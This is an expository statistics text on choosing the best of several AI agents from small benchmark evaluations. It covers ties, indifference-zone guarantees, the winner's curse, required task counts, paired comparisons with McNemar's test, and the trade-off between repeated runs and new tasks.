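Five equal agents at 50% therefore tie for first place almost a quarter of the time. Ties are much more common at 90%, as they were for two agents. Eisenberg, Stengle and Strang (1993), in *The Asymptotic Probability of a Tie for First Place*, found that as the number of players grows without limit, the chance of a single winner approaches 100% for some kinds of score and does not converge for others. When scores have a maximum, as they do on any fixed set of tasks, they found that this chance falls to zero, because eventually several players reach the maximum. Agents at 50% are very far from that limit, since each has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 tasks, compared with about one in eight for an agent at 90%.

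### The best agent, the leading group and the complete order

Leaderboards print a full ranking, but a developer who will ship one agent needs only the name at the top. These goals differ greatly in difficulty. For the five agents between 50% and 58%, with random tie-breaking, 20 tasks give these results:

| Goal | 20-task evaluation | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best agent | 31% | 20% |
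| Pick the best two, in either order | 19% | 10% |
| Put all five in the right order | 2.1% | 0.8% |

A published ranking of five agents with similar accuracy, based on 20 tasks, therefore almost certainly contains an error. This matters little if the developer only wants a good agent. In this example, the top-scoring agent is one of the best two 56% of the time.

Larger benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly resampled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified many times and re-ranked its 173 entries each time. The two entries tied for the lead came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. They then gave each entry a range of ranks that covered at least 80% of its resamples, and grouped neighbouring entries whose ranges had a rank in common. The leading group had 13 members. Listing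 all 13 as plausible leaders is a fairer account of what the tasks can distinguish than naming a single winner.

A method that ranks models well overall can still make a poor top choice. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) examined six methods for predicting which vision-language model will do best on a new dataset. For each pair of methods, it checked whether the one with the better ranking also picked the more accurate model. The method with the better ranking picked the worse model in 25.7% of comparisons under one measure of ranking quality and in 43.1% under another, which is not much better than chance. Evaluators who want one good agent should therefore judge a method by the accuracy of the agent it picks.

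*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) reports how often a method finds the best language model, which it calls "identification probability", and how many labels the method needs to find one that is nearly as good. It also reports the 95th percentile, across trials, of the gap between the best model and the chosen one. This is useful because two methods with the same identification probability can make mistakes of very different sizes.

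### Sobel and Huyett's guarantee

Milton Sobel and Marilyn Huyett posed the problem for pass-or-fail processes in the *Bell System Technical Journal* (1957). For example, an engineer might want to know which of several manufacturing processes yields the most good units, or which type of component most often survives a fixed number of hours. Sobel and Huyett make the same assumptions as the binomial model for agents, including error-free grading.

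The experimenter first chooses two numbers, d* and P*. d* is the smallest lead at which finding the best process is worthwhile. Smaller leads fall in the indifference zone, where any process within d* of the best is acceptable. P* is the required probability of selecting the best process when it leads by at least d*. Sobel and Huyett tabulated the number of trials per process needed to meet this requirement for 2, 3, 4 and 10 processes.

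Their tables also work in reverse for a developer with a fixed number of tasks. With three agents and 20 tasks each, the guaranteed probability of correct selection is 60% if the best agent leads by at least 10 points, 90% for a lead of 25 points, 95% for 30 points and 99% for 40 points. After the evaluation, the developer can use the same pairs of numbers to judge the choice, with 60% confidence that the chosen agent's true accuracy is within 10 points of the best, or 90% confidence that it is within 25. These pairs don't give a range for the chosen agent's own accuracy.

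A weak evaluation can look more useful when it is judged with an indifference zone, and this is often justified. In the example with five agents between 50% and 58%, the evaluation finds the best agent only 31% of the time. But a developer who would accept any agent within 5 points of the best gets an acceptable one 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a random choice.

Sobel and Huyett also consider recommending every process tied for first place, which they count as correct if the best process is among them. With one agent at 55% and four at 50%, the best agent is alone or tied at the top 39% of the time, while choosing one leader at random picks it 32% of the time. Keeping all the tied leaders for another test is therefore an easy way to improve the chance of retaining the best agent, if the developer can afford the test.

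### The hardest case for a given gap

A guarantee has to hold whatever the true accuracies are, so Sobel and Huyett looked for the accuracies that make a correct selection least likely. They proved that, if the best agent's accuracy stays the same, its chance of being chosen rises whenever a rival gets worse. A correct selection is therefore least likely when every rival is exactly d* behind the best, the smallest gap the guarantee covers. Statisticians call this the slippage configuration. *Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making* (2017) notes that it is the worst case for many selection procedures, and traces the practice of designing procedures around it to Bechhofer.

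The best of the five agents spaced 2 points apart has an accuracy of 58% and wins 31% of the time. If all four rivals had an accuracy of 56%, its lead would still be 2 points, but it would win only 24% of the time.

Planning for the hardest case is therefore cautious. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) gives the difference between worst and typical cases as the main reason procedures with this kind of guarantee collect more data than they usually need. A developer who knows nothing about the rival agents can't avoid this caution, but it is wasteful if earlier tests have already shown that most of them are weak.

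The gap between the best agent and its rivals does not completely determine the hardest case, because the whole group can be anywhere on the scale from 0% to 100%. For two agents, the hardest position is the symmetric one around 50%. Wu and Chen worked out what happens when an evaluator selects the best t agents out of m. When t is exactly half of m, the symmetric position is still the hardest once the number of tasks n is large enough. Otherwise the hardest position moves away from it by approximately

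(m − 2t) × C × n^(−1/2) × e^(−nΓ),

where C and Γ are positive numbers that depend only on the gap. Picking one agent from three or more makes m − 2t positive, so the hardest accuracies are slightly higher than the symmetric ones.

The peak shifts because more than one weaker agent can outrank the best agent in the same evaluation. A wrong choice requires at least one of them to do so. The sum of their individual chances is largest at the symmetric position, but it counts an evaluation twice when two of them outrank the best. These overlaps become slightly rarer as all the accuracies rise, so correcting for the double counting moves the peak upwards.

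With a large gap, the shift becomes negligible as the number of tasks grows. Wu and Chen calculated it for four agents and a gap of 40 points, where the symmetric position puts the best agent at 70% and the others at 30%. The hardest case is 0.36 points above that position with 20 tasks and less than 0.01 points above it with 80.

Their formula is less informative when agents are close in accuracy and the task set is small. With a gap of 5 points, the factor e^(−nΓ) is still 0.98 at 20 tasks, so it has barely begun to decay. But Sobel and Huyett found through calculation that the symmetric position is a good approximation from about ten trials per process, and they used it for the larger entries in their tables.

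The same approach extends to choosing several agents. *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (2017) applies Bechhofer's indifference zone to finding a leading group, and counts a selection as correct only if it includes every member of the group.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's score tends to overestimate its true accuracy, because an agent is more likely to win when it has been lucky. Suppose ten agents all have a true accuracy of 50%. Each agent's score averages 50%, but the highest of the ten scores averages 67%. A developer who relied on that score would expect the winner to pass two-thirds of future tasks, when it would pass about half.

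The number of tasks each agent passes, X, follows a binomial distribution. All m equally accurate agents pass y tasks or fewer with probability P(X ≤ y)^m, so the top score exceeds y with probability 1 − P(X ≤ y)^m. Adding these probabilities for y from 0 to 19 gives the average top score in tasks passed. If every agent's accuracy is 50%, the average top score is 56.3% of tasks for two agents, 59.4% for three, 62.9% for five and 67.0% for ten.

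A confidence interval is reliable for an agent chosen before the evaluation, but not for one chosen because of its score. An agent with a true accuracy of 50% passes 15 or more of 20 tasks about 2% of the time, and its 95% Wilson interval then lies entirely above 50%. With ten such agents, the best one passes 15 or more 19% of the time.

The bias can also lead to a bad decision when the developer compares the winner with an agent that wasn't among the candidates. Suppose the version already in use has a well-established accuracy of 60%, and ten new candidates each have a true accuracy of 50%. The highest-scoring candidate will score above 60% in 76% of evaluations, so a developer who trusts that score will usually replace the existing version with a worse one.

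Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks randomly in half, ranked the entries on one half and scored the winner again on the other, repeating this 200 times. The average difference between the two scores was 2.38 points for the winner and 1.43 points for the entry in second place. Among equally good entries, those near the bottom of a ranking have the opposite bias and score too low.

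They also propose a correction for evaluations that have no spare tasks. It draws many random samples of the tasks, finds the winning agent in each sample, and measures how far that agent's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. The estimated bias is the average excess, scaled down because each sample is smaller than the full set. In the split-half test, this correction reduced the error for first place from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

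On the full benchmarks, the correction lowered the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The leaders on SWE-bench Verified lost 0.90 points, which is more than most of the improvements that set a new record there in 2025. The two largest corrections, 3.07 and 3.86 points, were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Even these are well below the 17 points in the example of ten equal agents, partly because the benchmarks have more tasks than the example. Their entries also differ in quality, so luck has less effect on which one wins. And because the entries all attempt the same tasks, an easy selection of tasks raises all their scores without favoring any one of them.

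Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues prove that, among equally good entries, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, just as the spread of a single score does. They also warn that the correction may leave some bias or remove too much when the true differences are about as large as the sampling noise. A 5-point gap on 20 tasks is about as large as that noise or smaller, so the correction is a poor substitute for new data.

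A developer can reliably remove this bias by running the winner again on new tasks. For ten agents and 20 tasks, this adds 20 runs to the original 200. Luck is as likely to raise the new score as to lower it, so on average the score equals the agent's true accuracy, and its confidence interval works as intended. The tasks have to be new because the agent may have won partly because the first 20 happened to suit it. The developer also has to use the new score only to measure the agent, since running the top three again and keeping the best brings back some of the bias. The bias grows further when a developer selects agents on the same tasks round after round.

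## How many tasks are enough for a chosen level of reliability?

On 20 tasks each, a developer picks the better of agents A (true accuracy 50%) and B (55%) about 62% of the time. Adding tasks helps, but slowly. If each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks once, the normal approximation gives these results for the same two agents:

| Tasks per agent | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|
| 20 | 62% |
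| 50 | 69% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 200 | 84% |
| 500 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Each of the first 20 tasks adds an average of 0.6 percentage points to the probability of correct selection. Between 200 and 500 tasks, each extra task adds about 0.03 points.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, traced the same kind of curve with real results. They took the stored answers of several hundred language models on four large question benchmarks, drew subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions, and counted how often a subset ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They then found the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which the rankings agreed at least 80% of the time. With 10 random questions from the MMLU benchmark, that gap was 20 points, and with about 250 questions it was 2 points or less.

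The formula for independent samples gives a required accuracy gap of 18.5 points for 10 tasks and 3.8 points for 250. With 250 questions, a smaller gap was enough to rank the real models, probably because they all answered the same questions, which usually makes comparisons more precise. With 10 questions, the gap had to be slightly larger than the formula gives, partly because Yauney and colleagues count a tie as a failure to rank the models correctly.

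The number of questions needed also depends on how close the models' scores are. Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. No method of choosing 25 questions could reliably rank those pairs.

### Calculating the number of tasks

To find the required number of tasks, a developer can run the approximation backwards. Write δ for the gap, V for p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and P for the desired probability of correct selection. The approximation is

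P ≈ Φ(√n × δ / √V).

Let z be the point on the standard normal curve with a share P of the distribution below it. It is 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%. The expression inside Φ has to equal z, so √n × δ / √V = z, and therefore

n ≈ z² × V / δ².

The developer doesn't know p and q, but can plan for the hardest case, in which the two accuracies are equally far above and below 50%. V is then (1 − δ²)/2, and the formula becomes

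n ≈ z² × (1 − δ²) / (2δ²).

For a 5-point gap and 95% reliability, this is 2.706 × 0.9975 / 0.005, or 540 tasks per agent. The same calculation gives:

| Gap | 80% correct | 90% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 885 | 2,052 | 3,381 |
| 3 points | 393 | 912 | 1,502 |
| 5 points | 141 | 328 | 540 |
| 10 points | 35 | 81 | 134 |

These approximations are good. Sobel and Huyett tabulated 142, 329 and 541 trials for a 5-point gap, and 9, 21 and 34 for a 20-point gap.

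Halving the accuracy gap between two agents quadruples the number of tasks needed for the same reliability. The noise in the lead must also halve, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. A gap of 5 points therefore takes four times as many tasks as a gap of 10, and a gap of 2 points takes 6.25 (2.5²) times as many as a gap of 5.

The number of repeated runs needed also grows with the inverse square of the difference between two agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares AI coding agents by AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. With three runs each, the weaker of two agents using the same model came out ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws. A significance test would need about 20 runs of each agent to detect a difference of 0.0095 and about 66 to detect one of 0.0053. The second difference is 1.8 times smaller and takes 3.3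 times as many runs, which is close to 1.8 squared. This growth is steep but much slower than exponential, which is how Bjarnason and colleagues describe it in their own power analysis.

The hardest case overstates the number of tasks needed when the agents' accuracies are far from 50%. If a developer is confident that the better of two agents passes at least 95% of tasks and the other at most 90%, Sobel and Huyett's table gives 149 tasks for 95% reliability instead of 541. For four agents, it gives 239 instead of 850. Earlier evaluations of the same agents can often justify such an assumption, but a guess is not enough, because the guarantee no longer holds if the assumption is wrong.

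### Five or ten agents

With more agents, the best one has to beat all its rivals at once, so z gives way to a larger number, h. For m agents, h is the solution of

∫ Φ(w + h)^(m − 1) φ(w) dw = P,

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral is the probability that one normally distributed score, raised by h standard deviations, beats m − 1 others. The number of tasks per agent is then

n ≈ h² × (1 − δ²) / (4δ²).

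For two agents, h is √2 times z and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For 95% reliability, h is 2.33 with two agents, 3.06 with five and 3.42 with ten. When the best agent leads every rival by 5 points, the requirements, to the nearest ten tasks, are:

| Number of agents | 80% correct | 90% correct | 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 330 | 540 |
| 3 | 270 | 500 | 730 |
| 5 | 420 | 670 | 930 |
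| 10 | 600 | 890 | 1,170 |

At 95% reliability, ten agents need about twice as many tasks each as two agents do, but the total rises from about 1,080 runs to about 11,700 because every agent has to attempt every task. At 80% reliability, going from two agents to ten more than quadruples the number of tasks per agent. Sobel and Huyett proved that, for a large number of agents, the number of tasks per agent grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. For a 10-point lead and 90% reliability, they calculated that ten agents need 222 tasks each and 101 agents need 378 each.

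These figures are for the hardest case, with every rival exactly 5 points behind. If some rivals are weaker, a developer can skip many of these runs by stopping tests of those rivals early.

### Why a significance test needs more tasks

Many evaluation guides recommend many more tasks because their numbers are meant for a significance test. They limit false alarms to 5% and usually also require a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

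Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives the required size from these two conditions. The standard deviation of the observed lead is √(V/n). The lead must exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. For the lead to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. The true gap therefore has to equal 2.80 standard deviations, and

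n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ².

Detecting a 5-point gap near 50% accuracy takes about 1,570 tasks per agent. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* uses a slightly different version of the formula and gets 1,565. The paper also checked its formula by simulation. For agents at 85% and 87% accuracy, the formula gave 4,724 tasks, and simulated tests of that size detected the difference 80.2% of the time.

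For the same 5-point gap, choosing the better agent 80% of the time takes only 141 tasks, about one-eleventh of the 1,570 needed to get a significant result 80% of the time. The developer chooses correctly whenever the better agent finishes ahead, by any margin, but a significant result requires a lead that equally good agents would rarely produce. With 141 tasks each, the better agent, B, has a significant lead only about 13% of the time. With 1,570 tasks, a developer who picks the leader is right 99.7% of the time.

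The same difference appears when the number of tasks is fixed. For agents near 50%, these are the smallest gaps that each standard can handle 80% of the time:

| Tasks per agent | Gap for a correct choice | Gap for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 points | 40 points |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 4.6 points | 15.2 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 1.6 points | 5.4 points |

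The significance figures for the three named benchmarks come from Sabr Research. A model that leads by less than these figures is still more likely to be the better one. Sabr Research's conclusion that a benchmark cannot distinguish models with smaller gaps is true of a significance test at 80% power.

Rules of thumb can mislead if they come from a different kind of score. In Miller's example, 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gap, and Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. The example assumes that both agents answer the same questions and receive continuous scores with little noise, so the the difference between their scores on a question has a variance of 1/9. For independent pass-or-fail runs near 50%, that variance is about 1/2, and the same test needs about 4,360 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the test would detect a 3-point gap only 27% of the time, although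 the better agent would finish ahead 91% of the time.

Another common mistake is to include the variance of only one agent, which gives about 785 tasks for a 5-point gap instead of 1,570. The smaller number is correct for comparing one agent with a fixed, known accuracy, but here both scores are noisy. With 785 tasks per agent, the test has 51% power instead of 80%. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* shows that a common shortcut for shared tasks also underestimates the requirement by a factor of two when models are close, and that widely used power-analysis tools reproduce the error. A developer can check a calculator for independent samples by entering accuracies of 50% and 55%, which should return about 1,570 tasks per agent.

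Simulation requires no formula and is useful when tasks carry different weights or allow partial credit. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates an evaluation and estimates the smallest gap that evaluation can detect.

### When to use each standard

A developer who has to ship one of two new agents that cost the same should choose the one with the higher score, without waiting for a statistically significant result.

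The significance test is more suitable when a false claim of improvement would do harm. Others will rely on the claim when a company announces that B is better than A or a researcher publishes a new method. Even if two agents are equally good, one will usually score higher, so announcing every leader as an improvement would produce many false claims.

Replacing an agent already in use falls between these cases. Switching may require new safety checks, retraining staff or paying more per request. The developer needs enough evidence that the improvement justifies the switch, which may call for a larger lead but not necessarily a significant one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises developers to plan around the smallest improvement that would change their decision, and to write it down before seeing any results. This is good advice under either standard because it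 stops the observed lead from determining what counts as a worthwhile gain.

Jarmak also recommends giving no verdict when an evaluation is too small to detect the relevant difference. This is right for a public claim, but it discards useful information when someone has to choose between equally expensive agents.

Significance testing on a small task set also distorts the size of the improvement. Jarmak explains that weak experiments miss most real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. On 20 independent tasks, with accuracy near 50%, an agent needs a lead of about seven tasks, or 35 points, to reach significance. Agent B leads A by that much about 4% of the time, and A leads B by that much almost 1% of the time. A developer who reports only significant results would therefore overstate the 5-point gap at least sevenfold and name the wrong agent in almost one report out of five.

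### How much a wrong choice costs

If two agents are only 5 points apart, choosing the worse one may not seem important enough to justify hundreds of extra tasks. Expected loss, the gap times the chance of a wrong choice, measures what is at stake:

expected loss ≈ δ × Φ(−√n × δ / √V).

A 20-task evaluation has a 37.6% chance of picking the worse of agents A and B, for an expected loss of 1.9 points. Choosing at random would lose only 2.5 points on average, so the evaluation saves 0.6 points.

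A larger gap makes each mistake more expensive but also less likely. The expected loss is highest when the gap is about 0.75 standard deviations of the observed lead. Near 50% accuracy, the maximum is approximately 12/√n percentage points:

| Tasks per agent | Loss with a 5-point gap | Highest loss at any gap | Gap with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 12 points |
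| 50 | 1.5 points | 1.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 0.8 points | 0.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 500 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |

The developer can therefore also choose the size of a set by limiting the expected loss, which doesn't require guessing the gap. About 145 tasks per agent keep the expected loss below 1 point for any two agents. By this standard the objection is largely correct, because a developer comparing two agents for ordinary use rarely needs the 540 tasks that 95% reliability requires, let alone 1,570.

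The objection is weaker when there are many candidates. With one agent at 55% accuracy and nine at 50%, an agent chosen on 20 tasks is on average 4.1 percentage points less accurate than the best one, compared with 4.5 for an agent chosen at random, because 20 tasks are rarely enough to identify the best agent.

Small losses also add up when an agent handles many requests. A loss of 1.9 points means about 19,000 extra failures per million requests. Testing A and B on 200 tasks each instead of 20 takes 360 more runs and reduces the expected loss by 1.1 points, or 11 failures per thousand requests. If a failure costs as much as one evaluation run, the extra testing pays for itself after about 33,000 requests. If a failure costs 100 times as much, that falls to about 330 requests.

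When agents are very accurate, the difference in percentage points can understate the loss from choosing the wrong one. Choosing an agent with 90% accuracy over one with 95% doubles the number of failures that users see. If each failure could delete data or send money to the wrong account, that difference may justify a much larger evaluation.

Expected loss is also an average over possible evaluations. The developer choosing between A and B loses either nothing or the full 5 points, and 1.9 points is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who makes many such choices can reasonably plan around the average, while someone making a single choice that is hard to reverse may care more about the 37.6% chance of choosing the worse agent.

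When Srinivasan and Menzies compare methods for choosing agents, they measure both how much less accurate the chosen agent is than the best affordable one and how often a method finds the best agent. Under their main measure, a choice is successful if a significance test finds no significant difference between the chosen agent and the best one. They warn that a high score on this measure means little when a benchmark can separate few agents.

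### Starting with a few dozen tasks

Early in development, a change to an agent often shifts its accuracy by much more than 5 points. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic engineering post, recommends starting with about 20 representative queries, because a change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 tasks, an agent with an 80% success rate finishes ahead of one with a 30% success rate more than 99.9% of the time, and the lead is statistically significant about 90% of the time. Five tasks would be enough to choose the better agent at least 95% of the time.

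Anthropic argues against waiting for a larger set because tasks become harder to write over time. Teams often delay evaluation because they think they need hundreds of tasks. Product requirements translate naturally into tests at the beginning, but later the team has to work out what success means from a system that is already running.

Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks. With 20 tasks, an evaluation identifies the better agent 80% of the time if the gap is about 13 points, and 95% of the time if it is about 25 points. With 50 tasks, the corresponding gaps are about 8 and 16 points. The recommended range is therefore suitable for finding major improvements, but not for choosing between two polished versions of the same agent.

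Developers don't know in advance which kind of change they are testing, but the scores give some indication. If a change really raised accuracy from 30% to 80%, the new version would solve ten more of the 20 tasks on average, with less than a 1% chance of leading by three or fewer. Once successive versions differ by only two or three tasks, the improvements are probably too small for 20 tasks to rank reliably, and the developer can either add tasks or accept the expected loss.

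## What changes when agents share tasks or are run several times?

So far every agent has had its own random sample of 20 tasks. Most developers instead give all the agents the same tasks, and some run each task several times because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Sharing tasks makes the ranking more reliable and requires no extra runs. Repeating tasks also helps, but usually less than using the same number of runs on new tasks.

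### Only discordant tasks affect the ranking

When agents A and B attempt the same tasks, any task that both pass or both fail adds the same amount to each score. B's lead therefore depends only on the discordant tasks, which one agent passes and the other fails. It equals the number of tasks that only B passes minus the number that only A passes.

Write b for the probability that only B passes a randomly drawn task, and a for the probability that only A does. The gap δ is b − a, and the share of discordant tasks, D, is b + a. On a single task, B's lead is +1, −1 or 0. The square of the lead is 1 on a discordant task and 0 on any other, so it averages D. Subtracting the square of the average lead gives a variance of D − δ², and over n tasks the difference between the two scores, as shares, has variance

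(D − δ²) / n.

Suppose A has a true accuracy of 50% and B has 55%. If passing a task told nothing about whether the other agent would pass it, 50% of tasks would be discordant and the variance would be the same as with separate samples. Agents tend to find the same tasks easy, so the real share is usually lower. If it is 20%, only B passes 12.5% of tasks and only A passes 7.5%. The standard deviation of B's lead on 20 tasks then falls from 3.15 tasks to 1.99. Exact sums over the possible numbers of discordant tasks give these results:

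| Discordant tasks | Better agent ahead | Tie | Worse agent ahead | Correct selection, with a coin flip for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as with separate samples) | 56.4% | 11.9% | 31.7% | 62.4% |
| 30% | 58.1% | 15.1% | 26.8% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 59.8% | 18.1% | 22.1% | 68.8% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 24.9% | 12.3% | 75.2% |
| 5% | 64.2% | 35.8% | 0% | 82.1% |

With 20% discordant tasks, the developer picks the better agent, B, 3.4 percentage points more often, and the agents tie 6.2 points more often. A finishes ahead 9.6 points less often. B still leads by one task on average, but its lead varies less around that average. This makes a lead for A rarer and a tie, which is only one task away from the average, more common.

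On average, only four of the 20 tasks are now discordant, compared with ten when the samples were separate, so a tie is more likely. But B wins 62.5% of the discordant tasks, up from 55%, so each one is better evidence. Again assuming that the developer knows the rates but not which agent is which, the probability that an agent with a one-task lead is the better one also rises from 55% to 62.5%. In the last row of the table, B passes every task that A passes, so the developer can choose wrongly only if the agents tie and the coin flip picks A.

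In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller argues for paired comparisons of language models. Sharing tasks lowers the variance of the difference in accuracy by twice the covariance between the agents' results, divided by the number of tasks. In the 20% example, both agents pass 42.5% of tasks, instead of the 27.5% expected if their results were unrelated. The covariance is therefore 0.425 − 0.275 = 0.15, and subtracting twice that lowers the variance per task from 0.4975 to 0.1975. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that sharing tasks cancels only the variation in difficulty that affects all agents equally, so an agent's particular advantage on certain tasks still adds variance to the comparison.

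A discordant share of 20% is plausible but slightly optimistic for agents near 50% accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference on one task is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's result with accuracy p. Near 50% accuracy, about 25% of tasks are then discordant, and the developer picks the better of A and B about 67% of the time.

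Developers also need fewer tasks when agents share them. In the earlier formulas, D − δ² replaces the variance for separate samples. With 20% discordant tasks and a 5-point gap, 95% reliability takes about 214 tasks per agent instead of 540, and 80% takes about 56 instead of 141. For ten agents, if every pair has the same discordant share, 95% reliability takes about 460 tasks per agent instead of 1,170.

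### The exact McNemar test

The usual significance test for two agents on shared tasks is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant tasks, those that one agent solves and the other fails. If the agents were equally accurate, each discordant task would be like a fair coin flip, as likely to favor one agent as the other. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. This probability is the p-value, and the result is significant if it is below 5%.

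*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example comparing an old and a new method on 20 tasks. Both methods succeed on seven tasks and both fail on four. Only the new method succeeds on eight, and only the old method succeeds on the remaining one. The comparison uses only the nine tasks where one method succeeds and the other fails. If each method were equally likely to win each of these, the new one would win at least eight with probability 10/512. Doubling this to cover both directions gives a p-value of 3.9%, so the new method's lead of seven tasks, or 35 percentage points, is just enough to be significant at the usual 5% level.

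The same calculation explains the six-task minimum that Srinivasan and Menzies give. When all m discordant tasks favor the same agent, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. A six-task lead is 30 percentage points on a set of 20 tasks, 12 on a set of 50 and 6 on a set of 100. If the trailing agent wins one discordant task, the leader must win eight instead of six, and if it wins two, the leader must win ten.

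In the 20% example, the evaluation has fewer than six discordant tasks 80% of the time, which is too few for any result to be significant. B reaches a significant lead only about 1% of the time. The test is also stricter than the 5% level implies, because two equally accurate agents with the same discordant share would produce a significant result only about 0.5% of the time. Detecting the 5-point gap 80% of the time takes about 620 shared tasks, compared with 1,570 in each of two separate samples.

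In a common approximation, a lead is significant if dividing it by the square root of the number of discordant tasks gives more than 1.96. A 4–0 split gives 2 and passes, although its exact p-value is 12.5%. The exact calculation is easy with 20 tasks, so there is no reason to use the approximation. The developer also has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because stopping as soon as the lead looks convincing produces more false positives.

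### Noise from tasks and noise from runs

When agent B solves a task that agent A fails, B may be better suited to that task or may have been lucky on that attempt. Running each task several times helps distinguish the two.

Suppose an agent has its own probability of passing each task. Its score then varies for two reasons. Another sample of tasks might be easier or harder, and another run on the same task might turn out differently. Write T for the variance of the pass probabilities across tasks, and W for the average variance of a run on a given task. W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the agent's probability of passing task i. If the agent attempts n tasks with r runs each, its average score has variance

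T / n + W / (n × r).

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs per task shrinks only the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives this formula for repeated answers to a question, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive it for agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. With one run per task, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), so the binomial formula already includes both.

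Miller's example assumes that the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average accuracy is then 50%, T is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard deviation of the agent's score is:

- 11.2 points for 20 tasks run once
- 7.6 points for 20 tasks run five times
- 5.0 points for 100 tasks run once
- 6.5 points for 20 tasks run an unlimited number of times

The second and third designs both use 100 runs, but the 100 runs on 20 tasks give only as much information as one run on each of about 43 tasks. Even unlimited runs on the 20 tasks would give a less precise estimate than one run on each of 100 tasks.

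Repeats can help more when the developer compares two agents on the same tasks. T then becomes the variance of the difference between the agents' pass probabilities from task to task, which is small if they find the same tasks hard. W becomes the sum of the two agents' run variances, because sharing a task doesn't make their luck on it cancel. With one run each, T and W add up to D − δ², which is 0.1975 for A and B. The table gives the probability of correct selection if most of this variance comes from runs (W = 0.15) or from tasks (T = 0.15):

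| Design | Runs per agent | Mostly run noise | Mostly task noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one run each | 20 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 100 | 79% | 71% |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 85% | 72% |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 87% | 87% |

Running each task five times is worthwhile in the first case but adds almost nothing in the second. In both cases, 100 runs are better used on new tasks than on repeats. Repeats also reduce ties, because a score can take 101 values instead of 21. In the first case, the chance of a tie falls from 18% to about 5%.

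Wang's measurements mostly resemble the first case. With about 1,000 answers per question on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation from runs was typically more than twice the standard deviation from questions. For two models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that a lead must be about 12 points to be significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

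Wang also compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, one version led by 1.7 standard deviations, which is not quite significant. Averaging each task's results over five successive training checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5. These results support repeating runs when the agents are closely related and the supply of tasks is fixed.

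### When to repeat runs and when to add tasks

If new tasks cost nothing, a developer can estimate average accuracy most precisely by using a new task for every run. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for automatically generated versions of coding tasks, where the variance for a fixed number of runs is lowest when no version is repeated.

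Tasks for agents are often expensive to write, though. Suppose a new task costs as much as c pairs of runs, where a pair means one run by each agent. Minimizing the variance for a given budget leads to the following number of runs per task:

r ≈ √(c × W / T).

If a new task costs as much as ten pairs of runs, it is best to use five or six runs per task when most of the noise comes from runs, and two when most of it comes from tasks. These numbers apply to a developer who still has to pay for the tasks. If no tasks beyond the existing 20 are available, extra runs are the only way to improve the comparison.

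Repeating an evaluation doesn't measure how the agents would do on tasks outside the set. Wang gives the example of two models, A and B, whose training data happened to include some of the evaluation's 100 questions. Each model answers the questions it has seen correctly and fails the rest, and by chance B saw 5% more of the questions than A. B would win every repeat by the same margin, but only because of which questions leaked. B really is better for a developer who cares only about those 100 questions, but 1,000 repeats are no more useful than one for predicting future performance.

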